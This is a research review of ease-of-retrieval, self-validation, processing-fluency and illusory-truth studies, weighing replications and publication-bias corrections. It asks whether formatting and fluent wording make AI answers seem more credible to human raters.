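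Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed a task that sets these two explanations against each other. They asked 40 female students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Twelve examples are more evidence than six, but they are also harder to find. The students then rated themselves on three questions about assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety. These were the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more assertive:

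| Number of examples | Assertive examples | Unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who described 12 assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than students who described 6. The result reversed for unassertive acts, where students who described 12 rated themselves as more assertive than those who described 6. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people treat difficulty as information, so a student who struggles to find a twelfth example of assertiveness seems to infer that they can't be very assertive.

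The interaction in this experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .07), but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students (p < .02). These students were also told that others had found the task easy or difficult. They were expected to rely more on their own experience when it seemed unusual, but this made no significant difference. In a third experiment, people could attribute how the task felt to background music, and the effect of ease disappeared. This is what should happen if people use the feeling as information and then discover that it has another cause.

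### Ease as a source of thought confidence

In 2002 Tormala, Petty and Briñol proposed that the ease of generating thoughts affects people's attitudes by raising their confidence in those thoughts. Suppose one student has to list two objections to an exam policy and another has to list ten. The first finds the task easy, takes this as a sign that the objections are sound, and relies on them. The second finds it harder and trusts the objections less, and so may end up opposing the policy less despite having listed more objections.

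In three studies, Tormala and colleagues had people read a persuasive message and then produce a few or many thoughts for or against it. How easily the thoughts came mattered mainly for people who were thinking carefully, and their confidence in their thoughts accounted for the effect. This contradicted the common view that ease is a shortcut for people who aren't thinking much. In 2007 Tormala and colleagues added an explanation that doesn't depend on confidence. When people struggle to produce the thoughts an experimenter has asked for, they also have unrequested thoughts on the other side. Someone struggling to find a tenth objection, for example, may start to notice advantages.

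If ease matters because of what people take it to mean, then changing its meaning should change its effect. Briñol, Petty and Tormala reported this in 2006. People who had learned to see ease as a good sign were more influenced by a few thoughts than by many, which is the usual pattern, while people who had learned to see it as a bad sign showed the opposite. Gascó and colleagues later found something similar for where thoughts come from. Thoughts that people believed came from inside them had more influence when the researchers described intuition as accurate, but thoughts they believed came from outside had just as much influence when the researchers described external sources as trustworthy.

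So ease may have no fixed effect on confidence. All of this assumes, however, that the few-versus-many task affects judgments in the first place.

### The size of the effect

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies. They separated experiments meant to reproduce the original effect from those meant to weaken or reverse it. In the experiments meant to reproduce it, when the judgment directly concerned what people had recalled, the average correlation between the task (listing few or many examples) and the judgment was .253, a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups.

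They also asked how much of the effect felt ease accounts for, using a mediation analysis:

Total effect = a × b + c′

The effect of the task on felt ease is a, and the relationship between felt ease and the judgment among people who did the same task is b. The product a × b is the part of the task's effect on judgment that occurs through felt ease, and c′ is the rest. In the studies that measured ease, a × b averaged .114 and c′ averaged .105, so ease accounted for about half the effect. Its share was smaller under other reasonable assumptions about measurement. The rest of the effect can't come from people counting their examples, because that would shift judgments in the opposite direction. It might come from opposing thoughts that come to mind uninvited.

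But even the half attributed to ease is uncertain, because experimenters randomly assign the number of examples, not how easy each person finds the task. An assertive person will probably find assertive examples easily and also rate themselves as assertive, which makes b positive even if ease has no influence on the rating. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm found a similar pattern in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, which studied how people come to like or dislike things that have appeared alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. In two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total, the number of items to recall changed how easy recall felt but had no detectable effect on liking. Yet people who found recall easier showed stronger effects of the pairings.

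The meta-analysis gives a little support to both Schwarz's approach and Tormala's on the question that divides them. The effect was slightly larger among people who were more involved in the topic, as Tormala and colleagues predicted. But it was smaller when experimenters made people think more deeply in other ways, such as by motivating them to be accurate, which fits the view that ease is a shortcut.

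### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the average effect in published studies is too large. Weingarten and Hutchinson tried several corrections and concluded that this bias had inflated the ease-of-retrieval effect by up to a third. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks the bias explains the whole literature. His argument, in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, depends mainly on how much weight to give large studies.

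One of the corrections, called PET, fits a line relating each study's result to its standard error, which is smaller in larger studies. It then extends the line to a standard error of zero to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. Weingarten and Hutchinson obtained .104 this way. Because that was significantly above zero, they followed the usual advice to use a related correction, PEESE, which gave .193. Schimmack noticed that seven results from groups of fewer than ten people, six of them from a single dissertation on children, strongly influenced the line. When he gave larger samples more weight, the estimate fell to almost zero.

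| Analysis | Estimated effect (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, no correction | .253 |
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, PEESE | .193 |
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, trim-and-fill (adds results that seem to be missing) | .159 |
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, PET | .104 |
| Schimmack, same data, PET weighted by sample size | .006 |
| Schimmack, new set of published studies, weighted | −.016 |

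Schimmack's estimates are close enough to correlations to compare directly. His new set included only published articles, with one main test from each study, and 83 percent of its 128 tests were significant. He puts the typical sample in this literature at 53 people. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of .25 only about 44 percent of the time, and one of .16 about 20 percent of the time. Because 83 percent is far more than these rates would produce, a great many nonsignificant tests must be missing.

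Missing tests show that the published average is too high, but not that the true effect is zero. Weingarten and Hutchinson point out that PET, a correction for publication bias, tends to give estimates that are too low. Small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. For example, researchers may recruit fewer people when they expect a big effect. Schimmack's essay includes no reply from Weingarten and Hutchinson, so this defence is only partial. It relies on their original paper and a general weakness of such corrections.

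Large replications are more informative because they don't need correcting. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,325 people and found no significant effect (p = .25). According to Schimmack, this was the only one of the project's 12 replications that failed, so careless participants don't explain the result very well. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated the experiment with 661 people and also found no significant effect. Even if the small differences in both studies were in the predicted direction, the upper limits of their 95 percent confidence intervals would be correlations of about .09 and .12, below the .159 and .193 that Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated after correction.

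Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies of eyewitness confidence, with 343, 350 and 312 people. Witnesses gave few or many reasons for having identified someone, or few or many examples of their memory being strong or weak. None of the studies found that this affected how confident witnesses were in their identification. In three of the four studies, counting the replication, the number of reasons or examples affected how difficult people found the task. They apparently noticed the difficulty but didn't treat it as a reason for doubt.

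The effect may be unusually hard to find with the assertiveness task, since most people have a settled view of their own personality. Weingarten and Hutchinson did find smaller effects when people recalled things about themselves. Schimmack allows that a few other results could be real, such as those from studies where people judged how expensive a shop is after recalling some of its cheap products. People have less settled opinions about a shop's prices.

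*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) is the closest recent test to a rater's job. It reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 128 people gave either two or six reasons why ambiguous headlines might be true, or why they might be false. People who argued for the headlines rated their credibility at 4.92 out of 9, and people who argued against them rated it at 3.65. The number of reasons made no detectable difference, and a second experiment with 135 people had the same result. This is only weak evidence against an effect of ease, because even the two-reason task felt hard (median difficulty 6.83 out of 9), and the first experiment's results are compatible with an effect of most of a point in either direction.

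The few-versus-many task therefore probably has little or no effect on how people see their own personality. It is less certain whether the task affects thought confidence in careful readers of a persuasive message, as Tormala and colleagues claim. The large replications didn't test that claim, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of small studies that have failed to replicate.

### Replications of self-validation effects

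A limited search found no preregistered or independent replication of a self-validation effect as of late 2026, though one may exist. Even the newer studies come largely from the same circle of researchers. For example, *The Effects of Overt Head Movements* (Horcajo, Higuero and colleagues, 2019) tested whether nodding changes how athletes' positive or negative self-talk affects their performance. Briñol and Petty are among its authors, and Horcajo is also an author of the solar power study.

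The experiments are still fairly small. In Carroll and colleagues' first study, 84 students wrote three positive or three negative thoughts about raising tuition fees, then completed word fragments, some of them given words that suggested being prepared and others given words that did not. Their thoughts affected their attitudes more after the words about preparation. Two further studies used more natural ways of making people feel prepared and found that thought confidence helped explain the result. The researchers chose the first study's sample size by assuming an effect as large as the average in two earlier studies of aggressive facial expressions that Briñol and Petty co-wrote, so 84 people were too few if publication bias had inflated that average.

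Some of the methods also resemble implicit priming, in which exposure to certain words is supposed to change later behaviour, and facial feedback, in which an expression is supposed to change a feeling. Schimmack mentions both, and large replications have cast doubt on them. Word fragments about preparation are a form of priming, and nodding is at least similar to facial feedback. The self-validation results could still be true, but these similarities are a reason to want a replication before relying on any particular validating variable.

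Researchers published positive results on ease of retrieval for more than two decades before large samples failed to reproduce the original finding, so the number of successful self-validation studies is also less reassuring than it looks. Still, self-validation makes a more demanding prediction, because the same manipulation has to make strong messages more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. It could also be true even if ease has no effect on confidence, since people might still rely more on thoughts they feel sure of. It is fairly plausible that thought confidence matters, but much less certain that nodding, posture or word puzzles can change it.

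### A confident speaker and a confident listener

The confident tone of an answer such as "cold definitely drains the battery" is separate from a reader's confidence in their own thoughts about it. If the tone made a reader who disagreed surer of those thoughts, it could even strengthen their objection.

Speakers can convey confidence without saying that they are sure, for example by letting their pitch fall. *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) found that this makes speakers more persuasive only under some conditions. Researchers disagree about when explicit statements of certainty make speakers more persuasive. In 2010 Uma Karmarkar and Tormala reported that expressing certainty helps non-experts persuade, while experts persuade more by admitting doubt. They argued that people take more interest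 in a message when the speaker's confidence and expertise don't match.

A direct replication of one of their experiments, with 1,018 people, did not support this. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain. Expressing certainty raised persuasion by 0.28 standard deviations for experts (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52) and by 0.10 for non-experts, which was not significant. The overall effect was 0.18. The results favoured the confidence heuristic, a simpler idea that people find speakers who sound certain more persuasive whether or not they are experts.

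The effect of 0.18 is small, but the study was much larger than most on thought confidence. It doesn't show that the speaker's certainty made readers surer of their own thoughts, because they may have taken that certainty as a cue that the recommendation was good. To test between these explanations, researchers would need to measure readers' confidence in their own thoughts and add an unconvincing recommendation. The speaker's certainty would make that recommendation more persuasive if readers used it as a cue, but less persuasive if it made them surer of their own objections, as self-validation predicts.

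## Processing fluency and what makes text easy to process

Processing fluency is the felt ease of taking something in. Psychologists distinguish two kinds, which Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) define in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* by what makes the text easy. Perceptual fluency is ease that comes from physical features such as contrast, typeface and layout. Pale yellow letters on a white screen, for example, are hard to read. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping meaning, for example because the content is familiar. A sentence full of unfamiliar terms can be hard to understand even when it is clearly printed.

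Polish could affect both how easily readers take in an AI answer visually and how easily they understand it. Bold type and bullet points change how the page looks, while smooth wording makes the meaning easier to follow. A heading probably does some of each, since it breaks up the page and shows what comes next.

Researchers disagree about whether the source of processing ease matters. Some think ease feels much the same whatever its source, so any kind should affect any judgment. Some experiments by Whittlesea in 1993, which Vogel and colleagues describe, suggest otherwise. People judged whether a word was related in meaning to words on an earlier list. Putting the word at the end of a sentence that made it predictable affected their answers, but making it visually clearer did so only when the experimenter had told them that appearance was relevant. If raters make the same distinction, bullet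 points may add less to an answer's credibility than smooth wording.

### Changing and measuring ease

Researchers usually study perceptual fluency by changing how a statement looks but not its wording. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in colours that stood out against a white background, such as blue and red, and others in less visible colours, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the more visible statements true more often.

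Conceptual fluency is harder to change on its own, because repeating a statement makes both its meaning and the look of its words familiar. Vogel and colleagues addressed this by using paraphrases. Someone might first read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" and later "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". The second sentence keeps the meaning but changes most of the wording and word order.

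Researchers can check whether a change worked by timing people as they read, tracking their eyes, or asking how easy the text felt. These measures can disagree, and so can two measures of time. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used predicted reading times to compare texts by people with rewrites by language models. The rewrites had a slightly longer predicted time per word (233.4 milliseconds against 229.9) but a slightly shorter total (115.6 seconds against 117.1) because they contained fewer words. Both differences were under 2 percent. These results are some reason to doubt that machine text is always easier to read than human text.

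Reading time also reflects more than difficulty. A rater who notices a mistake may slow down to check it, and a bored one may skim a difficult paragraph. Felt ease depends on what the reader expected. Someone who expects a legal notice to be very hard may find it surprisingly easy, even if it takes them twice as long to read as a news story of the same length. A study that measures only time could therefore miss the feeling that is supposed to affect judgment.

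### Reading an answer and thinking of a reply

Ease of reading doesn't always go with ease of retrieval, which is how easy it feels to come up with one's own thoughts. A rater could read the formatted battery answer effortlessly and suspect it is wrong, but struggle to think of a reason. Another might find a cramped, clumsy answer tiring to read but immediately think of three objections.

Ease of reading and ease of retrieval can have opposite effects on how convincing a wrong answer is. If easy reading makes claims seem true, it should make the answer more convincing. But clear writing may also make a mistake easier to spot, so objections could come to mind more easily. If people trust objections that come easily, they would find the answer less convincing. The failed replications of the assertiveness experiment don't settle this, because they concern ease of retrieval and provide little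 evidence about ease of reading.

### Misreading the source of a feeling

One explanation for why ease affects judgment is misattribution, as with the memories of confidence in the 2002 experiments. Someone reading a clearly printed claim might mistake the ease of reading for familiarity, conclude that they have seen the claim before, and take that as a sign that it is true. The mistake is understandable because familiar things are easier to process, but in this case the ease came from the print.

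Novemsky and colleagues reported evidence for this explanation in 2007. A hard-to-read font influenced people's choices, but not when they realised that the font caused the difficulty. People may even overcorrect. *When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) cites a 2004 study by Oppenheimer in which people judged how common things were. When they had an obvious alternative explanation for the ease they felt, they discounted the ease too much.

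Headings and bold type very obviously make text easier to read, so raters might discount their effect in the same way. Smooth wording is harder to notice, and a rater who finds an explanation easy to follow may well credit the explanation rather than its wording. On this account, the least noticeable polish could influence raters the most.

### Surprise at unexpected ease

A second explanation is that people respond mainly to ease they didn't expect. In a 1998 experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, people read ordinary and invented words aloud and said which they had seen earlier. They were especially likely to "recognise" invented words such as "phrawg", which look strange but sound like real words. People processed these more slowly than ordinary words but found them more familiar, presumably because they were easier to process than their spelling suggested.

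Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found a similar pattern for judgments of truth in 2008. They showed people a series of statements, followed by one in high or low contrast. High contrast made the last statement seem truer when the earlier ones had been in low contrast, but contrast had no detectable effect when it stayed the same throughout.

Raters usually see two answers together, and if one is formatted and the other plain, the difference in how easily they can be read is obvious. An experiment that shows each rater a single answer, like the test described earlier with four versions of the battery answer, might therefore underestimate the effect of polish in ordinary rating work. Polish might also stop having an effect if every answer is polished.

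The first explanation predicts nearly the opposite, because putting a formatted answer next to a plain one also makes it obvious why one is easier to read. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by showing the same answers singly to some raters and in pairs to others.

### A learned link between ease and truth

Neither explanation fully accounts for why people treat ease as a sign of truth rather than, say, triviality. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that they learn to. (The truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement truer when it has been repeated or is otherwise easy to process.) People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has only one true version but many false ones. They are therefore likely to hear "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" far more often than they hear it placed in any particular wrong city. If true statements are easier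 to process because people hear them more often, ease is a reasonable clue to truth.

If people learned to link fluency with truth, they should be able to learn the reverse. Unkelbach first reproduced the ordinary effect by manipulating fluency directly, then set out to teach people the reverse link. Participants judged easy statements, such as "The formula for water is H₂O", and learned after each one whether they were right. For some participants, the true statements were always in low contrast and the false ones always in high contrast. These participants then judged statements whose truth was hard to know, without feedback, and were more inclined to call the low-contrast ones true.

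Participants might simply have learned a rule about colours, such as "pale print means true", without changing how they interpreted ease of processing. The third experiment addressed this by training people with colour contrast and then testing them with repetition. People who had learned that easily visible statements were false judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, which suggests that they had learned something about ease in general.

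But the transfer has limits. In a 2016 experiment that Vogel and colleagues describe, Silva and colleagues repeated the training, then varied contrast and repetition at the same time. People applied the new lesson to contrast but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. People in the earlier experiment may have transferred the lesson to repetition only because no other kind of ease was available. Showing that people can learn a link in one laboratory session also doesn't show that they learned the everyday link in the same way.

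Scholl and colleagues asked whether people also learn when to rely on ease at all. They pointed out that people in the original training could often answer from knowledge, so it was hard to tell how much they relied on ease while learning. They therefore used statements that were all true but obscure, such as one giving the date of a volcano's latest eruption. In their first experiment, 88 students judged 56 of these statements and received rigged feedback. For one group, the feedback implied that easily readable statements were true and the others false, while for the other group it was unrelated to readability. Across five experiments, people relied on ease more when it had previously seemed to give correct answers.

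This fits the conclusion of Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but how people interpret that ease is not automatic. So readers can learn to stop trusting ease if they find out when it has misled them. A rater who never finds out whether the battery answer was correct can't learn this.

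### Do true statements feel easier?

The learned-link account assumes that true statements are usually easier to process. Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Truth feels easy*, which reports five experiments with 712 people in total. In the first, people rated true statements as easier to read than false ones. The second, a large preregistered replication, found this difference only when people knew whether the statements were true.

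In other experiments, people also rated correct calculations as easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. In the last experiment, a statement's truth affected how easy it felt to process, independently of how familiar it was.

These results partly support the account and partly undermine it. Everyone reads many statements that they know to be true or false, so people have plenty of opportunities to learn that true statements are easier to process. But ease seems to be linked to believed truth, and the link disappeared for statements whose truth people didn't know, which are the only ones where they need a clue. People may have learned a sound rule from statements they could judge and then applied it to statements they couldn't, where it doesn't work. The rule could still work to some extent in everyday life, where true statements may be easier to process because people have heard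 them more often.

The findings also make fluency harder to measure. If believing a statement makes it feel easier to read, raters who call an answer easy to read and correct may have found it easy because they already believed it. To show that ease affects belief, a researcher has to vary how easy the text is to read, as Reber and Schwarz did with colour.

### What happens when false statements become easy

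If the learned link between ease and truth is sound, a reader can use ease as a clue to truth. In an invented example, half of 1,000 statements are true, and 60 percent of the true ones read easily, compared with 40 percent of the false ones. Of the 500 statements that read easily, 300 are therefore true, so an easily read statement has a 60 percent chance of being true, compared with 50 percent for a statement picked at random.

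| | Reads easily | Reads with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| True | 300 | 200 |
| False | 200 | 300 |

Of the 500 easy statements, 300 are true, so the probability that an easy statement is true is .60. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(true | easy) = (.60 × .50) / (.60 × .50 + .40 × .50) = .60

A reader who accepts every easy statement and rejects every difficult one will be right 60 percent of the time. This strategy takes no effort and is modestly more accurate than guessing.

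If writing tools make false statements as easy to read as true ones, so that 60 percent of each read easily, then 300 of the 600 easy statements are true. The probability that an easy statement is true falls to .50, so ease no longer helps readers tell true statements from false ones. A reader who still believes easy statements with 60 percent confidence is overconfident by 10 percentage points and cannot detect the change from the text.

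The probability depends on the ratio between the two rates of easy reading, here 60 to 40, and on how many statements are true to begin with. If 80 percent of statements were true, an easy one would still be true with probability .80 even if ease no longer helped readers tell true statements from false ones. So when fluency takes little effort to produce, easy text may still be reliable, but its ease is no longer a reason to trust it.

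Making text easier to write doesn't always make ease of reading a weaker sign that a statement is true. In a podcast episode about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur the difference between skilled and unskilled people or make it clearer, depending on the circumstances. Similarly, in the invented example, if a tool raised the share of true statements that read easily to 90 percent and the share of false ones to only 50 percent, a statement that read easily would have a .64 probability of being true, slightly higher than before.

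### Evidence from job applications

The best evidence that text can stop being a useful clue to effort once it becomes easy to produce comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well proposals were tailored to the job, from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT, writing a well-tailored proposal took time and thought, so employers could infer a worker's effort from it. That effort predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

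Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same increase was equivalent to a $14.85 cut. Proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, higher scores were associated with less effort.

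The scores also stopped predicting how well hired workers did. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker's chance of completing the job with a five-star rating was about 1.7 percentage points higher for each extra point in the score. Afterwards, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. The later sample was smaller, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Both estimates cover only workers who got the job, so neither shows how rejected applicants would have done.

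This is only indirect evidence about fluency, however. A tailored proposal shows that the worker read the job description, but it needn't be easier to read than a generic one. Galdin and Silbert also scored more general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone, and employers paid no significant premium for these even before ChatGPT. The study supports the general argument that a sign of quality loses its value when it becomes easy to produce, but it doesn't show that readable prose was ever such a sign.

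Other studies of applications had similar findings, though they differ on some details. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website and found that access to its AI tool made cover letters better tailored, especially those of weaker writers, and brought workers more callbacks. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants' letters improved most, but these applicants got no more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid less attention to. The paper concluded that language models make cover letters less informative.

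Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, apply the argument to truth, claiming that readers trust fluent text as if it were still hard to produce. In their experiment with 81 people, participants who saw only the text gave fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). So people couldn't tell the two apart, but the study had no clumsy versions for comparison, so it can't show that fluency misled them.

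The hiring data count somewhat against the claim. Employers came to trust tailored proposals less, and their response to the scores began to weaken soon after ChatGPT appeared. They may have adjusted too little, since they still paid a premium for a score that no longer predicted good work. But employers see how their hires turn out, and that kind of feedback helped people in the experiments by Scholl and colleagues.

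### Do headings, lists and bold type help readers?

The argument about raters assumes first that formatting makes an answer easier to process. Educational researchers have studied this through text signals, which emphasise the structure or particular parts of a text without adding content. *Construction of Cognitive Maps to Improve Reading Performance by Text Signaling* divides them into physical signals, such as bold type, underlining and highlighting, and verbal signals, such as headings and summaries. It also reports that people generally learn better with signals that guide their attention.

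There is fairly good evidence that headings make text easier to process. Hyönä and Lorch (2004), in *Effects of topic headings on text processing*, tracked adults' eye movements as they read two texts that each covered several topics, one with headings and one without. Headings made the sentences that introduced each topic easier to process, both on first reading and when readers looked back. Readers also mentioned more topics when they summarised the text that had headings. These benefits don't necessarily mean that people read the whole text faster.

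Lists have more mixed effects. Seki, in *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, found that people recalled a list better when its items were set apart than when they ran on in continuous text. A second experiment suggested that this was because a separated list let readers go back to the items they wanted. A series of five studies tested bullet points in health flyers, letters and recipes. In three of them, bullet points helped people remember the listed items, though less so when the items were of different kinds. In two, bullet points made people remember less of the surrounding text.

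Bullet points can also disrupt reading. Eye-tracking experiments for a BBC call centre in Glasgow compared layouts of the documents that staff search while answering callers. People read more fluently, and later found information faster, when they had first read plain text. Starting with fully bulleted text disrupted their reading on every measure of eye movement. Bullets may be less useful for showing what matters when everything is bulleted than when only a few items are.

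There is less direct evidence on bold type. The nearest comparison may be underlining. In *How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing*, Zhang, Hyönä and colleagues underlined the topic sentences in a text for some readers. They found that the effect depended on how people read. One group, whom they call topic structure processors, spent plenty of time on topic sentences whether or not these were underlined. Bold type may do little for such readers, because they already look for the main points.

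So the first premise is true of some formatting and some readers. Headings and short lists probably make parts of an answer easier to find and remember, but heavy formatting can make an answer harder to read. Most of these studies measured memory or eye movements, while the argument about raters depends on how easy the text feels to read, which could differ from both. The formatted battery answer is probably short enough to benefit from its formatting. But its list might help a rater remember the three causes without helping them notice that the overall explanation is wrong.

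The case for wording is stronger. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a randomised study by Google researchers in which 4,563 people read either original texts or versions that a language model had simplified with the aim of keeping the content. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medicine, law and finance. People who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions, a modest gain in understanding and not just in how easy the text felt. A rater who understands an answer better may be more likely to notice that it is wrong, but the study did not test this.

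## Whether easy text is judged more true

Headings, short lists and simpler wording can make an answer easier to process, but this makes it more believable only if people judge easy claims truer than difficult ones. The best evidence that they do comes from repetition, which makes a statement familiar and therefore easier to process. Print contrast is more like headings and bold type than repetition is, but its effect on judged truth is much less certain.

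### How the experiments work

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repeated opinions, recounts that the same people judged further sets two and four weeks later, which included some statements they had already seen. They rated the repeated statements, including false ones, as more valid than the new ones. This is the truth effect, which many researchers call the illusory truth effect.

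Most later experiments fit into a single session. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, used a typical procedure:

1. People read 60 statements about invented products, each for at least five seconds.
2. They solved ten sums, which took about 50 seconds and kept them from rehearsing the statements.
3. They rated 120 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Half were the statements they had just read and half were new, in random order.
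4. The researchers compared the average ratings of repeated and new statements.

A computer picked each person's first 60 statements at random from the same 120, so a statement that was new to one person was a repeat for another. Repeated statements therefore couldn't get higher ratings just by being more plausible.

In one study, 527 participants rated repeated statements truer than new ones, although reading a claim twice gives no extra evidence for it. During the first reading, labels identified some statements as advertising and others as summaries of scientific studies. Participants later rated repeated advertising claims slightly less true than other repeated claims, but the difference was not significant. Whether advertising made up 20 or 60 percent of the first reading also had no detectable effect. Participants apparently treated familiarity as a sign of truth even when most of the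 familiar statements came from advertisers.

### How large the effect of repetition is

Researchers usually report the truth effect as a standardised difference, called d:

d = (average for repeated statements − average for new statements) / standard deviation

If repeated statements average 4.0, new ones 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5.

In 2010 Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke combined 51 studies and calculated the effect of repetition on judged truth in two ways. Comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition gave a d of .39 (95 percent confidence interval .30 to .49). Comparing repeated statements with new ones in the final test gave .50 (.43 to .57). The first figure may be lower because a before-and-after comparison requires people to judge each statement when they first see it, and later research suggests that this weakens the effect.

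Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They used Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, the average was .57 (.51 to .64) before any correction for small-study effects, the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects. The researchers then applied PEESE, one of the corrections used for ease of retrieval:

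g = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error)² + error

The corrected estimate, β₀, was .37 (.30 to .44), about a third less than the uncorrected average. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of .37 means that a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of an unrepeated one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

No correction of this kind is fully reliable, and most of the 182 studies were not preregistered. But the evidence for the truth effect is much stronger than the evidence for the ease-of-retrieval effect, which large replications failed to find. Bell and colleagues easily found the truth effect in more than 500 people.

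True effects also vary widely from one result to another, with a standard deviation of about .51 before correction, calculated from the variances in the supplement. If they follow a bell curve around .57, roughly one in eight is zero or negative. Some of this variation comes from experiments designed to weaken the effect, for example by telling people that a statement was false.

The article's published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, includes estimates for different kinds of study from a revised draft:

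| Statements or procedure | Corrected effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factual statements | .41 | .33 to .48 |
| News headlines | .17 | .01 to .34 |
| True statements | .46 | .36 to .56 |
| False statements | .33 | .23 to .42 |
| Exact repetition | .36 | .29 to .44 |
| Repetition in different words | .63 | .35 to .91 |

Repetition also made false statements seem truer, and its effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements. The argument about raters requires similar evidence that polish helps wrong answers as well as right ones.

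The effect for paraphrases is informative because they repeat only a statement's meaning. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues had only six results for paraphrases, with a nonsignificant average effect of .22. The newer estimate is based on 16 results and suggests that familiar meaning is enough to make a statement seem more true. It doesn't show that paraphrases work better than exact repetition, because different studies tested the two.

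Repetition also seems to increase confidence. In three sets of experiments, 247 people made 29,490 truth judgments and rated how sure they were of each one. They were more confident about repeated statements, especially those they judged true. The effect did not depend systematically on whether the statements were actually true, and it was weaker a week after the first reading than after ten minutes. This is close to what the argument about raters predicts, except that the ease came from repetition.

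### Print contrast

In the most often cited study of visual ease, Reber and Schwarz found that students more often judged statements about cities true when the colour of the print stood out. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the less visible statements true at about the chance rate and the more visible ones true more often than that, whether or not the statements were correct.

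But the effect of visibility on judged truth was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at d = .13 in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*. With an effect of that size, a randomly picked truth rating of an easily visible statement would be higher than one of a less visible statement about 54 percent of the time. In a 2006 study by Parks and Toth, ease of reading had no significant overall effect on judged truth, and an interaction involving it had a d of .12.

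Two other studies found much larger effects, but under special conditions. Silva and colleagues give a d of .51 for the 2008 study by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, and values from 1.09 to 1.65 for Unkelbach's second experiment. In the 2008 study, high contrast made a statement seem truer when it followed several low-contrast statements. Unkelbach's experiment first trained people to link contrast with truth or falsity, so its results show how strongly people can learn to use contrast, not how much they normally use it.

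The finding on unexpected ease matters for raters, who often see a formatted answer beside a plain one. Aktepe and Heck (2025, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*) tested it again in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They showed statements in blocks of high or low contrast and varied the length of the blocks, so a switch to clearer print could come after a short or a long run of pale print. In one condition they added a colour calibration phase, which is useful online because screens differ.

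Aktepe and Heck found that people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but didn't judge them truer. A sudden change in contrast made no difference either. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with those of published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

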